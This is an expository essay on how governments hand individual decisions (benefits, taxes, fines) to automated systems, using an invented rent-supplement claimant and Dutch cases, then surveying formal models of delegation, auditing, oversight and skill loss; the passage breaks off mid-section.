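# How governments hand decisions to automated systems step by step

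## What governments hand over, and in what stages

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about particular people that officials used to make, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a worker owes, or whether a driver must pay a fine. The practice is much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces its use in the Dutch student grants office back to the mid-1960s. Operational decision-making is also the most common purpose for which government bodies deploy AI, according to a House of Lords finding cited in *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025).

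An operational decision applies existing rules to one person or case, as when an agency grants a benefit or raises a debt. Policy choices determine whether the benefit should exist and how generous it should be. Lawyers have reason to distinguish the two. *A Tale of Two Automated States*, a chapter on administrative law, says that automating policy design would require public authorities to state their objectives and preferences explicitly, and that words such as "discretion" and "arbitrariness" mean very different things in the two settings. In an operational decision, discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in light of the circumstances, and this freedom is a large part of what governments hand over.

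### From the legislature to the software

When a legislature creates a benefit, it passes a statute and leaves the rest, including decisions on claims, to a minister. The minister answers for an agency, whose managers assign the claims to officials. At each step, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out and usually knows more about the cases than the principal does.

Software adds a branch to this chain. The agency's managers commission the system, often from an outside vendor, and programmers turn the statute into code. The official who uses the system did not choose it and usually cannot change it, but she may still have to sign the decisions it produces.

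We therefore need to distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. Different people could hold the two long before computers. Chang and Brewer (2022) observe that senior officials may hold more formal authority, but the officials who meet the public are more likely to affect citizens' lives. Computers can also shift real authority to software developers. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) describe a small group of developers at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, who propose new applications and changes to existing ones. Management must approve each proposal, so the group has no formal power to decide, but in practice it steers much of the agency's software.

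### One claim, six stages

A handover is a step in which a system takes over part of a decision that an official used to make. An invented example shows which part is handed over at each step. Anna Berg earns 1,600 euros a month, rents a flat for 900 and applies for a rent supplement. By statute, the state pays whatever part of the rent exceeds 30 per cent of household income. Her brother, who earns 1,000, has slept on her sofa for six weeks since his divorce and has registered at her address to receive his post. The statute does not define "household", so it leaves open whether he belongs to Anna's. If he does not, 30 per cent of income is 480 euros and she receives 420. If he does, household income rises to 2,600, 30 per cent of that is 780, and she receives 120.

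At first the computer only stores the file. A caseworker reads Anna's form, telephones her, concludes that the brother will soon move out, calculates the amount as 420 and types the letter. The agency holds formal authority and lets the caseworker exercise it. The caseworker also has real authority, though a superior may have to sign. She sees everything Anna sent and can ask for more. Going back to paper would require cabinets and filing clerks, but no one would have to judge cases differently.

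In the next stage, the caseworker enters the rent, the incomes and the number of people in the household, and the program calculates the amount. She keeps the formal power to award, and she still decides the one contested fact, whether the household has one person or two, because she enters the number. But whoever programmed the formula now controls it, and she may see only the inputs and the total. To go back to using the computer only for storage, the agency needs up-to-date tables and staff who can do the calculation. That is easy until legislators start to write formulas that nobody would attempt by hand. Less visibly, automating one step also forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it, as Bovens and Zouridis point out. A form with a box for household size, for example, doesn't record the circumstances behind the number, such as a divorce or someone sleeping on the sofa.

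Suppose the office now receives 10,000 claims a month, can investigate 600, and lets the system choose which ones. It pays the other 9,400 on the facts as stated. Formal authority over awards stays the same, but in practice the people who set the selection criteria control whom the office scrutinises, while the caseworker controls what happens to a claimant once her file arrives. If the system doesn't select Anna's claim, nobody asks about the brother. The caseworker sees only flagged files, sometimes without the reason for the flag, and no longer sees ordinary ones. To go back to choosing by hand, the office would need people who still know what an ordinary claim looks like. According to Zouridis and colleagues, Dutch taxation of small and medium-sized businesses has worked this way, with officials who have discretion handling the returns that an algorithm assigns to them.

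In decision support, the system scores, sorts or recommends, while an official makes the formal decision. When the caseworker opens Anna's file, she finds a recommendation to award 120 for a household of two. She can override it by making a different decision. She keeps her formal authority, but how much she keeps in practice depends on factors such as how many minutes she has for each file and how much trouble an override causes her. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, studied a Dutch food and product safety inspectorate whose software, INSPECT, produced a verdict from the inspector's observations. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict, so disagreeing took more work than agreeing. The caseworker can still read the whole file, but she does so with a recommendation in front of her. Experimenters have tested how far people follow such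 recommendations against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Reversing this step means removing the recommendation and giving staff the time and practice to reach a conclusion unaided.

In the next arrangement, the recommendation takes effect after ten days unless an official steps in. The official can still formally stop the decision, but real authority lies mostly with the people who designed the system and chose the ten-day period and the alerts. She sees a queue of cases and opens Anna's file only if something prompts her to. Most claimants therefore get an automated decision, which is an operational decision that takes effect without an official examining the case. If the office wanted an official to act on every claim again, at fifteen minutes each, it would need 2,500 working hours a month, or about seventeen full-time caseworkers, whom it may no longer employ.

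In the last stage, the computer decides alone. The population register lists the brother at Anna's address, the code counts anyone registered there for more than thirty days, and Anna gets a letter awarding her 120 euros. No official sees the file unless she objects. The agency keeps formal authority, provided the law lets a computer's output count as the agency's decision, but real authority lies with whoever wrote the thirty-day rule and, to a degree, whoever keeps the register.

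Returning a decision to officials is now much harder. The agency must hire and train caseworkers and rebuild their procedures. It may first have to find out what its own rules are. In two Dutch systems, for child benefit and income tax, Zouridis and colleagues report that even IT experts could hardly isolate the decision rules, because the software had grown by additions over many years. Staff could not delete a retracted decision from the record and could only attach a note that it was wrong. Other agencies had also come to depend on the output. The tax system's figure for a citizen's income goes into a national database that other agencies use to run their own means-tested schemes.

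Agencies do not move through these stages in order, so the stages are best read as a list of what governments can hand over. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects to all such schemes, arguing that authority shifts along a continuum as capabilities expand and trust develops, and rarely jumps between clear categories. That fits the recommendation stage well, where an official using the same screen can go from deciding cases to routinely approving recommendations within months. But a change in the law moved Dutch speeding fines from individual judgement to near-complete automation in 1990. One agency can also be at two stages at once. The Dutch tax computer decides about 90 per cent of some 11 million returns a year and, under pre-defined fraud-risk rules, sets the rest aside for officials.

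### Rules and scores

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote, such as "If a person has been registered at the address for more than thirty days, add that person's income." The same facts always produce the same answer, and an error in a rule affects everyone whose facts match it.

A risk score is a numerical estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a case is to involve error or fraud. Analysts use a statistical procedure on old claims with known outcomes to find the combination of features that best separates the faulty claims from the rest. If the score is well calibrated, a value of 0.07 for Anna means that about seven in every hundred past claims like hers contained an error, but it doesn't establish whether hers does. The score has no effect on her until someone decides how to use it. If the office has the budget to investigate 600 claims, for example, it may investigate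 the 600 with the highest scores, in which case the budget determines the cut-off and therefore who gets a visit.

An automated system's authority depends on what follows from its output and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. Simple programs often make the final decision because their rules are easy to code. In 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions, in a scheme with just under two million claimants, by applying formulas to registered data. The entitlement changed when a child turned six or twelve, and parents did not receive the underlying decision unless they asked for it. Zouridis and colleagues liken this to the Norwegian housing aid system that the legal scholar Jon Bing described as a "trivial type of legal decision fully automated", which nobody would think of calling artificial intelligence.

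*The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems differently. It puts automated tax processing under government "through" algorithms, where humans keep the primary role and software performs bounded tasks. It reserves government "by" algorithms for systems such as predictive policing platforms that allocate patrols. This classification has some merit, since people wrote every tax rule. But they wrote the rules in advance and for everyone, and tax officials never look at nine in ten returns. In an individual case, a plain tax program therefore has more authority than a machine-learning model whose score only sends the case to a caseworker.

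### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis give the best-known account of where the authority goes. They start from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which is about "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky argued that these officials in effect make policy, because policy is the sum of what they do.

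The old Dutch student grants office was a fairly pure street-level bureaucracy. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. The first computers stored data and printed the officers' decisions. As applications multiplied and the computers took on more of the work, the office had to sort cases into categories and treat the cases in each category alike. By the early 1980s officers still formally assessed each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept or reject what the computer proposed.

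In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment process in great detail. Form processors replaced the officers, and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle cases, but only through the screen. From about 1996 students increasingly entered their own data, and the form processors began to disappear too. The system-level bureaucracy that remains employs people to build and link systems, manage them, and answer the telephone or deal with objections.

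The Netherlands automated speeding fines faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a court could weigh the circumstances. Then the country moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a central computer system. Cameras record the number plate, and a fixed fine follows. Under the new law, a prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine because a road sign had been missing. The legislature had to change which facts counted as relevant to make this handover possible, and that change left officials little to judge.

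Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion has moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who choose definitions and settle vague terms in code. The thirty-day rule in Anna's case is one such choice. A caseworker's odd view of sofas would have affected only her own files, but the designer's view applies to every claimant in the country, so it is hard to say that governments have handed over only operational decisions. Designers can also get the law wrong. An administrative court rejected the grants system's interpretation of the travel expenses rules. Ministers and parliament had approved the money and the legal amendments along the way, but Bovens and Zouridis found that there had never been an explicit debate about the transformation.

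They also see gains from automation. A computer cannot look out of the window to see who has come by car, so that cannot influence its decision. A study they cite, by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, found that decisions had better legal quality when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors in that study arose where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. If that holds generally, the partly automated stages may be worse than either full automation or none.

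Two cases from one country are not enough to establish a general law, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. They expect the shift where statutes have an if-then form, where work is centralised, and where managers who want efficiency back the lawyers and system designers. The claim does not cover teaching, nursing or most policing.

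### What caseworkers keep

Lipsky thought that frontline work called for human judgement that no one could program, and a good deal of later research finds that officials still exercise it. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named two positions on the effect of technology. Under the "curtailment thesis", it reduces or abolishes frontline discretion. Under the "enablement thesis", it gives frontline workers and citizens additional resources for action. Frank Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, whose work Zouridis and colleagues report, concluded from two Dutch cases in 2007 that discretion had stayed on the work floor rather than moving up to the designers, but was hidden from managers, who now saw only what the system recorded. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that frontline workers used a digital tool only in part and preferred their traditional relationship with clients.

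Fewer studies have tried to measure the effect. De Boer and Raaphorst surveyed 549 inspectors, of whom 82 worked with INSPECT. Those 82 perceived slightly less discretion than the rest, though the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (standardised coefficient −0.086, p = 0.069). They also applied rules somewhat more strictly and, against expectation, took more account of the opinions of colleagues and others. Perceived discretion did not explain either of these differences. De Boer and Raaphorst write in one place that they found no evidence that discretion was curtailed and in another that they did, so readers on both sides may claim the result. The evidence for either reading is weak, because the survey compared users with non-users at one moment and measured discretion with a single statement, that the inspectorate's intervention policy felt like a harness, which concerns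 the policy rather than the software.

Anna's claim suggests that the objection is strong for systems that calculate, select or recommend, and weak for those that draw their facts from other agencies' databases and issue the letter themselves. As long as a caseworker fills in the household box, she can type "one", whatever the formula. Zouridis and colleagues concede that staff who enter a system's data can still steer it. Staff lose that influence when the entry comes straight from the population register. Where the system issues the letter itself, officials still handle the cases that the computer cannot process, such as a child born abroad, and those in which somebody objects to the decision.

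### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders often cannot tell which stage an agency has reached. Mark and Morison note that the Dutch public register lists only 5 per cent of the AI systems that government bodies have reported, and agencies in France and the United States have refused to release the code or methods behind their selection models.

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, which a given ministry may or may not meet. One example is the model by the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans of when a principal should give authority to an AI. Legal texts establish only formal authority, meaning who may decide. Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and testimony, so they come closest to showing why an agency handed something over, but governments tend to set them up after a failure. Litigation tests one system against the law, on the facts that the parties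 chose to contest. Statistical studies cover thousands of real decisions, but agencies seldom assign cases to a system at random, so a difference in outcomes may come from the cases rather than the system. Experiments remove that doubt by assigning people at random, but usually to a simplified task that affects no real claimant.

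## Models in which performance decides who decides

The simplest formal model of a handover compares what a decision costs when an official makes it with what it costs when a system does. Suppose that a wrong decision costs L euros, which covers the money wrongly paid or withheld, the work of putting the mistake right and the harm to the claimant. Officials get 6 per cent of claims wrong and cost 40 euros a claim. A system gets 8 per cent wrong and costs 1 euro. On average, a decision then costs

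- 40 + 0.06L euros if an official makes it,
- 1 + 0.08L euros if the system makes it.

If L is 500, the system costs 41 euros a claim and the officials cost 70, so an agency that wants to keep costs down hands the decision to the system. If L is 5,000, the system costs 401 euros and the officials cost 340, so the agency keeps its officials. The two costs are equal when 0.02L = 39, or L = 1,950.

A system can therefore take over the decisions while making more mistakes than the people it replaces. With these prices, its error rate can exceed the officials' by up to 39/L, which is 7.8 percentage points when a mistake costs 500 euros and 0.78 of a point when it costs 5,000. It also matters how quickly mistakes are corrected. For Anna Berg, the invented rent-supplement claimant, a mistake about her household costs 300 euros for each month it lasts. Counting only that money, a mistake corrected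 after six months costs 1,800 euros, which is below the break-even point, while one corrected after seven months costs 2,100 euros, which is above it.

An agency that counts only mistakes will reach a different answer. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves that any measure of failures that omits the cost of the human fallback will favour withdrawing a system that makes more errors than the humans, however expensive they are. In the example, such a measure favours officials even at L = 500, where they cost 29 euros more per claim.

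### Earning authority through audits

The cost rule assumes that the agency knows both error rates. In practice the agency has to estimate them, for instance by asking officials to decide a random sample of the system's cases afresh. It might, for example, set a performance test under which the system gets more to decide only once the agency is 95 per cent confident that the system errs in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

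If the true error rate were 2 per cent, a randomly chosen case would be right with probability 0.98, and n such cases would all be right with probability 0.98ⁿ. This probability first drops below 0.05 at n = 149, so an audit of 149 cases with no errors passes the test. If the auditors find one error, they need 236 cases.

The test often rejects good systems. A system that errs in 1 per cent of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 149 cases without a mistake. The agency can audit more cases and tolerate a few errors, but at 40 euros a case, even the 149-case audit costs 5,960 euros.

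Repeated testing has the opposite problem, because a vendor whose system fails can adjust it and try again. A system that errs in exactly 2 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt, so after fourteen attempts it has probably passed at least once. Halving the permitted risk at every attempt limits the total risk of a false pass, but deVadoss shows that the test soon becomes so strict that acceptable systems fail it too.

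An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If 1 per cent of claimants have income from abroad, and the system errs in 6 per cent of their cases and 1 per cent of everyone else's, the overall error rate is 1.05 per cent. The system is then within the permitted rate overall, but its error rate for this group is three times that limit. A random sample of 149 claims will typically contain one or two from the group, and often none. To collect 149 of them by random auditing, the agency has to audit about 14,900 claims, at a cost of 596,000 euros. The number of audits required is inversely proportional to the group's share of the caseload. An agency that can identify the group beforehand can sample it directly and needs only 149 audits, but it first has to suspect that the system makes more errors with this group.

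### Records that mislead

Even a large audit can overstate a system's accuracy if it measures final decisions while officials are still correcting the system's output. Suppose officials catch three-quarters of the mistakes made by the system that errs in 8 per cent of cases. Only 2 per cent of claimants then receive a wrong decision. If managers mistake that figure for the system's own error rate and withdraw the officials, the share of wrong decisions will rise to 8 per cent.

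Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". In one worked example, a system is right about 67 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, so the corrected output is right 90 per cent of the time and overstates the system's competence by 35 per cent. The remedy is to store each output before anyone corrects it and to judge the system on the stored outputs. Azevedo also gives a formula for how much checking an organisation can drop. Applied to the 8 per cent system, it implies that officials must still check two-thirds of all cases to keep wrong decisions at 4 per cent. Azevedo tested the wider theory mainly on simulated workflows, but this calculation requires only the system's error rate and the share of errors that officials catch. It assumes that officials catch errors as often when they check fewer cases.

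Easy cases can make a system look more accurate than it would be on the full workload, even when nobody corrects its errors. An agency has good reason to start a new system on simple claims. Suppose the system errs in 1 per cent of simple claims and 15 per cent of complicated ones. If the office receives equal numbers of both, the overall error rate is 8 per cent. In a trial where 95 per cent of the claims are simple, the rate is 1.7 per cent, and a large enough audit will correctly find that it is below 2 per cent. deVadoss considers fining whoever misdescribes the mix of cases that a system will face. No finite fine makes complete honesty the most profitable choice, but a larger fine reduces the error rate that a false description can conceal.

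Appeals are a worse guide to a system's error rate than audits. If a system wrongly refuses 80 of 1,000 applicants and only eight of the 80 appeal, the agency learns of eight mistakes and may report an error rate of 0.8 per cent. The people who don't appeal may well be those with the least time, money or command of the language.

A similar gap arises when a system chooses which claims to investigate. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that results from the selected cases alone cannot put any useful upper limit on what the selection missed. In the invented office that investigates 600 of its 10,000 monthly claims, those 600 files do not show how many of the other 9,400 are faulty. To rule out a fault rate of 1 per cent among those 9,400, officials would have to examine about 300 of them at random and find nothing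 wrong. The proof also covers more elaborate sampling schemes, which cannot reduce the order of magnitude of the number of claims officials would have to examine.

An official can check an eligibility decision by reopening the file and working out the right answer. Predictions of behaviour are harder to check because an earlier decision may prevent the outcome from being observed. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have turned up for trial. In child welfare, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are seen only in cases the agency chose to investigate. A fair comparison between an algorithm and the officials is then difficult because the officials may have acted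 on information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this problem formally.

Some models raise or lower a system's authority as its record changes, instead of granting authority after one test. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats the final decision as a weighted average of an AI's recommendation and an independently validated procedure's. The AI's weight depends mainly on validated evidence, and much less on the confidence that the AI reports. In simulations, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated procedure did better. Dixon also tried the policy on historical market data, where an investment portfolio can give the AI's recommendation a weight of 30 per cent. Eligibility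 decisions can't be averaged in this way, because Anna's brother either belongs to her household or doesn't, so a benefits agency would have to vary the share or type of claims that the system decides.

### Why a better system can mean less effort

All these calculations treat the officials' error rate as fixed. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), it depends on how hard the official tries, which in turn depends on who has the final say. The paper adapts a model of authority in organisations that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published in 1997.

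A principal must choose between several projects without knowing which is which. In a benefits agency, a project would be one way of settling a claim. Many of the projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing, which is worth zero. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal and βb to the official. The official's favourite is worth b to the official and αB to the principal. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the principal's and the official's interests agree. If α is 0.9, the official's favourite gives the principal 90 per cent of the best possible result.

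The official's effort, e, is the probability that she discovers the payoffs. It has a personal cost, g(e), that rises more and more steeply. The AI discovers the payoffs with probability E at no extra cost, and if it does, it recommends the option the principal prefers. The principal gives formal authority to either the official or the AI, and the official knows E when she chooses her effort. The one without authority reports its findings before the other decides.

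If the official has authority, she picks her own favourite when she has found it. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The payoffs are

- principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- official: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI has authority, the official's findings matter only when the AI has none:

- principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- official: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The official increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals the expected benefit. When she has authority, she gets b if she finds the answer and Eβb on average if she doesn't, so her effort satisfies (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e), where g′(e) is the burden of slightly more effort. When the AI has authority, her work is wasted whenever the AI finds the answer, so the condition becomes (1 − E)b = g′(e). Since β is at most 1, she tries at least as hard when she has authority as when the AI does. Under AI authority she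 is tempted, in the paper's phrase, to "fall asleep at the wheel". In both cases a better AI reduces her effort, because the left-hand side shrinks as E grows.

If the official's effort cost is g(e) = e²/2 and b = 1, her effort is 1 − Eβ when she has authority and 1 − E when the AI does. Take the case where α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and the AI finds the answer 60 per cent of the time (E = 0.6). With authority, the official chooses an effort of 0.7, and the principal gets 0.7 × 0.9B + 0.3 × 0.6B = 0.81B. Under AI authority, her effort drops to 0.4, and the principal gets 0.6B + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9B = 0.744B.

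| AI's success rate (E) | Effort if official has authority | Effort if AI has authority | Principal's payoff, official has authority | Principal's payoff, AI has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900B | 0.900B |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.810B | 0.741B |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.810B | 0.744B |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900B | 0.909B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.950B | 1.000B |

The principal should switch to the AI at E = 0.875. In this sense performance does decide who decides, but the threshold is high. Without any AI, the official makes a full effort and the principal gets 0.9B. The table shows that the principal gets less than this with an AI whose success rate is 0.3 or 0.6, whoever has authority, and that doubling the rate from 0.3 to 0.6 adds almost nothing. The principal gains from having an AI only once E exceeds about 0.89.

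The paper also gives a shortcut formula for cost functions of this type. In the quadratic case, the AI would have authority at E = 0.6 as well under this formula. However, the formula appears to invert the ratio of the two effort levels, so it is safer to use the payoff equations.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may benefit from making an AI less reliable than it could be, or even from biasing it in a way officials dislike, so that officials work harder to avoid relying on it. No benefits agency could defend biasing the AI, because claimants would bear the bias. But if officials barely slacken as the AI improves, or if their aims differ enough from the principal's, the principal always wants a better AI. Experiments would have to test whether real officials slacken.

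In the model, the AI either finds the right answer or returns nothing, and the official knows which. This assumption also fits government software badly. A program that counts Anna's brother as part of her household returns 120 euros, with no sign that anything is in doubt.

### What an intervention conceals

An official who supervises a system also has to decide when to step in. *Wait-and-See or Step in?* (Foarta and Sugaya, 2019) studies a principal who sponsors a series of projects, run by an agent who may be able or inept. Partway through each project, the principal receives a good or a bad signal. After a bad signal, the principal can stop the project and take a moderate loss, or let it continue and risk a larger one. If the principal stops it, nobody finds out how it would have ended.

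Some invented numbers show the trade-off. After a bad signal, the principal thinks the agent is equally likely to be able or inept. An able agent still succeeds 80 per cent of the time and an inept one never does. Stopping the project costs 40 and a failure costs 100. If the project continues, it fails with probability 0.6, so the expected cost is 60, and a principal who cares only about this project stops it. But stopping reveals nothing more about the agent. If the project continues and succeeds, the agent must be able. If it fails, the chance that the agent is able drops to one in six. Continuing costs 20 more on average than stopping, which the knowledge may be worth to a principal with many more projects to assign.

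Foarta and Sugaya prove that the principal should intervene less readily than the current project alone would justify, provided that the agent's ability is the only unknown and a failure is informative enough about it. The case for waiting is weaker when the agent also chooses how hard to work. The best policy can then be to intervene at the start, hold off for a while to learn, and intervene again after a long run of successes, because by then the principal has promised so much future work that the agent has little reason to try. Software doesn't choose how hard to work, but a vendor with a secure contract might reduce its effort, so even in this model a long good record is not a sufficient reason to stop checking.

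How much information is lost depends on the kind of decision. An official who overrules a recommendation about Anna's household can still establish the facts and note that the system was wrong. If a child protection office takes a child into care because of a risk score, nobody can observe what would have happened at home. In such cases the model also leaves out a drawback of waiting, which is that someone else bears the risk while the principal learns.

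### Trust in one kind of claim

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between delegating every possible decision and delegating decisions of a particular kind. To delegate every decision, the principal must trust the agent totally. This means that, for any quantity and any number t, if the principal learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, the principal must come to expect at least t too. If the agent may also have different aims, the condition is stricter. A principal who learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted would have to agree with the agent's ranking of the available actions.

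Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, the principal gives rain a 50 per cent chance, while a forecaster says either 60 or 40 per cent. The principal believes the forecaster is far too timid, because it always rains after a forecast of 60 per cent and never after one of 40. The principal should let the forecaster decide whether to bet on rain, whatever the price, because the forecaster never does worse than someone guessing at 50 per cent. Yet the forecaster would refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a euro if it rains, even after a forecast of 60 per cent, when the principal would buy it. So it makes sense for the principal to delegate these bets despite disagreeing with the forecaster about some of them.

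Better information alone doesn't justify delegation, even for one kind of decision. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice, who knows nothing more, always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he values every outcome either 4 too high or 3 too low from Alice's point of view. Across the twelve equally likely cases that the paper lists, letting Bob choose gives Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92, because his distorted values hurt her slightly more than his extra information helps.

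Herrmann and colleagues generalise the comparison by weighting each error by what is at stake and averaging over the decisions the agent will actually face. The cost rule, with its single L, is a simple version of this. If a benefits agency's system has a good record with wage earners, that supports handing over their claims, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle claims from shopkeepers whose income someone has to estimate. The agency could also give the system small claims and keep those where a mistake costs more than 1,950 euros.

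Sometimes the agent faces different decisions than the principal would have, which the paper calls a difference in reach. For example, a system with access to income registers might find people who qualify for a supplement but never applied. Comparing error rates on existing applications would miss both this advantage and any new mistakes the system made with people who hadn't applied.

An agency might use trial and error to learn which claims to delegate. In preliminary simulations, a standard trial-and-error method converged on the best choice, but Herrmann and colleagues caution that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

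### When the official makes the result worse

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that leaving the final decision to an official can make decisions worse if she and the agency disagree about how much evidence is enough. This can happen even though she can use all the system's information as well as her own, which makes leaving the decision to her look like the cautious option.

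Suppose an agency wants to investigate any claim with more than a 30 per cent chance of being faulty. The caseworker, who has to do the investigating, wants to investigate only if the chance is above 50 per cent. The system puts the chance for a particular claim at 40 per cent. The caseworker also has a private clue, perhaps from a telephone call. If such clues are right only 55 per cent of the time, this one moves her estimate to 45 or 35 per cent, depending on which way it points. She doesn't investigate in either case, although the agency would want her to. If such clues are right 80 per cent of the time, her estimate moves to 73 or 14 per cent, and the agency would agree with her decision either way.

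Xu proves that the agency gains from letting the caseworker decide exactly when her private information can push the estimate past both thresholds, in either direction. The example's 30 per cent threshold would result if a missed faulty claim meant a loss of 7 and a needless investigation a loss of 3. Investigating every claim with a score of 40 per cent then gives an average loss of 1.8. The average loss is 2.8 if the poorly informed caseworker decides and 0.92 if the well-informed one does.

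More information can make the caseworker less useful. At a score of 60 per cent, she and the agency both want to investigate. A clue that is right 65 per cent of the time can lower her estimate to 45 per cent, and she then drops a claim that the agency would still pursue. This clue raises the average cost from 1.2 to 1.89, whereas one that is right 90 per cent of the time lowers it to 0.54.

If the two thresholds differ and the official's clues are never conclusive, there will always be some scores at which the agency would do better to act on the system's prediction alone. Under the same conditions, giving her the most accurate available score can also be worse than giving her none. An agency could respond by acting automatically on some scores and referring the rest to officials. Xu describes such an arrangement in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of child maltreatment above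 certain risk scores go forward automatically and a social worker decides on the others. A law requiring an official to decide every case would prohibit such arrangements.

These proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. They also define a good decision as the one the agency prefers. If the agency is too eager to investigate, the caseworker's reluctance protects claimants, and a loss in the model may be a gain for them.

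### Where the assumptions fail in government

The cost rule works only if the agency bears, or at least counts, the whole of L. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit bears most of the loss herself. If a mistake costs 5,000 euros and only 300 of that appears in the agency's accounts, the agency calculates a cost of 25 euros a claim for the system and 58 for officials. It therefore hands the decision to the system, although officials are 61 euros a claim cheaper when the full loss is counted. L also varies with the kind of mistake, since a tenant may lose her flat after a wrongful refusal, while the treasury loses money on a wrongful award.

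Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows the AI's success rate, and Xu assumes that the agency knows the caseworker's threshold and the quality of her private information. A ministry that buys software from a vendor may know neither how often it fails nor why staff depart from its recommendations. Even a sound audit goes out of date. In deVadoss, each certified error rate applies to one unchanged version of a system and a stated mix of cases, but benefit rules and amounts change, and so does the mix of claimants in a recession.

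Average costs also leave out how mistakes cluster. Officials' mistakes tend to be scattered, but one faulty rule in an automated system can bring thousands of objections at once to an office that no longer has the staff to hear them.

Finally, the principal in these models can easily change her mind. In Foarta and Sugaya's model she can replace the agent at no cost, and in Dixon's she always has a validated procedure to fall back on. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, or whose remaining staff have lost the skill to decide claims, cannot assume that officials would still decide 94 per cent of claims correctly at 40 euros each.

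## Models in which handover becomes hard to reverse

Suppose an agency has handed 10,000 claims a month to the system and then learns that a wrong decision costs 2,500 euros rather than 500. Under the cost rule, a decision now costs 190 euros if an official makes it and 201 if the system does. Returning the claims to officials would save 11 euros a claim, or 1.32 million a year. But if the reversal cost, which includes hiring and training caseworkers, is 4 million euros, the agency needs about three years to recover it. A minister who faces an election in two years and counts only the savings before then will keep the system.

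A second agency has the same caseload, prices and error rates but never automated. It keeps its officials because they are cheaper. Because the two agencies differ only in their histories, this is path dependence, in which the end state of a process depends on where it started or on early steps. With a two-year horizon, both agencies keep what they have at any cost of error between 1,950 and about 2,780 euros.

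That range widens if officials have lost skill. If the rehired officials at first get 7 per cent of claims wrong instead of 6, each of their decisions costs 215 euros, and going back to human decisions saves nothing until they improve.

### Skill that fades with delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how such a loss of skill might come about. A learner faces many similar tasks, does some herself and gives the rest to an AI. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and so does the AI's, a. The share of tasks she delegates is p. Work done at skill s has an expected loss of (1 − s)², so perfect work loses nothing. Two equations give the rates at which her skill and her delegation change:

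- θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]
- p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning, which is faster when the learner does more of the work herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which is faster when she delegates more and has more to forget, and Δ sets its strength. She delegates more when her own loss exceeds the AI's and less when it is smaller, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep θ and p between 0 and 1. The learner responds only to current performance and never considers how delegating will affect her skill.

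The model has two stable end states. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. A rising curve separates the starting points that lead to each. If she starts out delegating more than the curve's value at her level of skill, she eventually loses all her skill.

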